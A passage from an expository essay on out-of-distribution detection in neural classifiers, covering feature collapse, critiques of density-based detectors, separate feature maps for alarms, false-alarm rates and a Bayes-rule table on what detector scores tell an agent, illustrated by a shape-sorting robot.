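The number of examples needed depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose the values of two features lie in a square with sides of length 10, and $\tau = 1$. The square can be divided into 225 cells, each small enough that any two points in it are less than 1 apart. With $n$ training examples, the expected share of familiar inputs in cells without an example is at most $225/(en)$, which is below 5% for about 1,700 examples. With 20 features, the same calculation gives about $10^{33}$ cells. Real features usually occupy only a small part of the space, so fewer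 examples may be enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features of a suitably trained network often separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Feature collapse violates this assumption by giving familiar and novel inputs similar features, even when the inputs themselves are far apart.

These theorems don't show how well a particular network will handle a particular kind of novelty. In the negative results, success means working in every allowed situation, so a few bad situations are enough to rule it out. A network can still do well in the situation its owner cares about.

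### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors are misconceived because they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A density score measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and a score based on the predicted probabilities measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. The group sees no simple fix for a classifier trained only on familiar classes.

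Some familiar images have several correct labels. An ImageNet photograph may show objects from two training classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. Scores based on uncertainty separated such images from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks trained or tested with ImageNet as the familiar data, these scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

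Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to the highest softmax probability improved detection of images from the Textures dataset for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

A defender of density scores can reply that many measurements are useful as indirect evidence, as a fever is evidence of infection. A density score's usefulness depends on how often novelty and low density occur together in the application. No method can answer the group's preferred question from familiar data alone, because the answer also requires an assumption about how novel inputs are distributed. The objection is strongest against detectors whose designers don't state this assumption.

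A more specific reply from people who build detectors is that the goal is to predict failures, whether or not the input is novel. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. They applied this to ordinary mistakes on test images as well as to adversarial and novel inputs. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (2025) likewise describes feature-based detection as an accurate and efficient way to find model failures, but says it can't show what in the image triggered the detection.

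This reply applies only to failures that change the features. The dogs among the cats are novel and misclassified, yet many have ordinary features. The robot can also correctly label a blue glass piece as a circle and still break it.

Another reply is that engineers often know roughly what the novel inputs will be. *Multi-layered maps of neuropil with segmentation-guided contrastive learning* describes a system that identifies types of brain cells in large image datasets, where the labels usually don't cover every type. To test whether SNGP could reject unknown types, the researchers trained it only on glial cells and made neurons half of the test set. This tests for the error that matters to the system's users, though it provides little evidence about novelty in general.

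Some researchers accept the sceptic's premise and change the training data. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (2024) acknowledges that novel and familiar inputs may be impossible to tell apart in feature space. To reduce the problem, it recommends training on outliers taken from real datasets or produced by a generative model. One earlier approach trains a generator together with the classifier, which must assign equal probability to every class when shown a generated image. This encourages the generator to produce images near the edge of the familiar distribution. Such a method would help the shape sorter with colour only if the generator produced shapes in other colours.

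### Generalising across a difference and raising an alarm about it

Li and colleagues also point out that engineers usually want a classifier to tolerate small changes in style. They choose architectures and augmentations that keep predictions stable when an image shifts or the camera changes. Using the same predictions to detect these changes works against that design.

The conflict is unavoidable only if the alarm depends on the network's predictions. If a network keeps colour in its features but gives it no weight in the output layer, it would label a blue circle correctly, and a density score could still detect the new colour. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the network keeps colour, and forcing it to do so can make its classifier worse, as Charpentier and colleagues found with coloured digits.

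A single feature space can contain everything in two separate ones, because the outputs of two maps can be joined into one longer vector. Yang and colleagues claim that a single feature space trained on single-domain data can't be best for detecting both other domains and unseen classes. This is wrong if it means that no single space could contain the features needed for both. It is more plausible as a claim about what training produces, since the two goals can conflict. But they don't exclude each other, as teacher-guided training improved both kinds of detection on average with a single network.

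Separate maps, as in domain filtering, avoid the problem that Charpentier and colleagues found. The classifier doesn't receive the colour information, so colour can't cause errors in its labels, and the other map can still trigger an alarm. The robot can then keep the label "circle" but call a person before choosing how hard to grip.

This arrangement does not determine which alarms the robot should act on. If the second map also responds to lighting, and a fifth of the pieces arrive under a new lamp, the robot would stop for each of those pieces. The engineer could train the second map to ignore lighting, but it might then miss anything that shows up only as a change in brightness, such as a reflective coating.

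Adding more maps also increases false alarms. If two maps each accept 95% of familiar inputs and their errors are independent, only 90.25% of those inputs pass both. With ten maps, the share falls to about 60%. To keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%, each of the ten could flag only about 0.5% of familiar inputs, so each would miss more novel ones.

### What low and high density say about an agent's knowledge

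Low density indicates that the training data contained few inputs with similar features. The network extrapolates more on such inputs, so an agent has a reason to check its answer or ask for help. The answer may still be right, for example when only the style of an image has changed.

High density indicates that the input resembles the training data in the respects that the features record. This is stronger evidence against novelty when the detector accepts fewer novel inputs. Suppose 10% of an agent's inputs are novel and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The table uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an input is novel, given the detector's decision. The middle row's acceptance rate for novel inputs is the share of NINCO images that MahaVar accepted.

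| Share of novel inputs accepted | Probability of novelty after acceptance | Probability of novelty after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (easy to detect) | 0.6% | 68% |
| 59% (as for NINCO) | 6.5% | 48% |
| 95% (identical features) | 10% | 10% |

If novel and familiar inputs have the same feature distribution, the decision provides no information, and the probability stays at 10%. The agent can't tell from the score which row applies, because that depends on novel inputs it hasn't seen.

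The agent therefore needs evidence that its features register the differences that matter for an action before it takes high density as a sign that it has enough information to act. The score can't provide this evidence, but the shape sorter's engineer could get it by showing the robot wooden and glass pieces of the same shape and checking whether the features change. If they don't, a score of −2 indicates only that the piece has a familiar outline and size, not how hard the robot should grip it.
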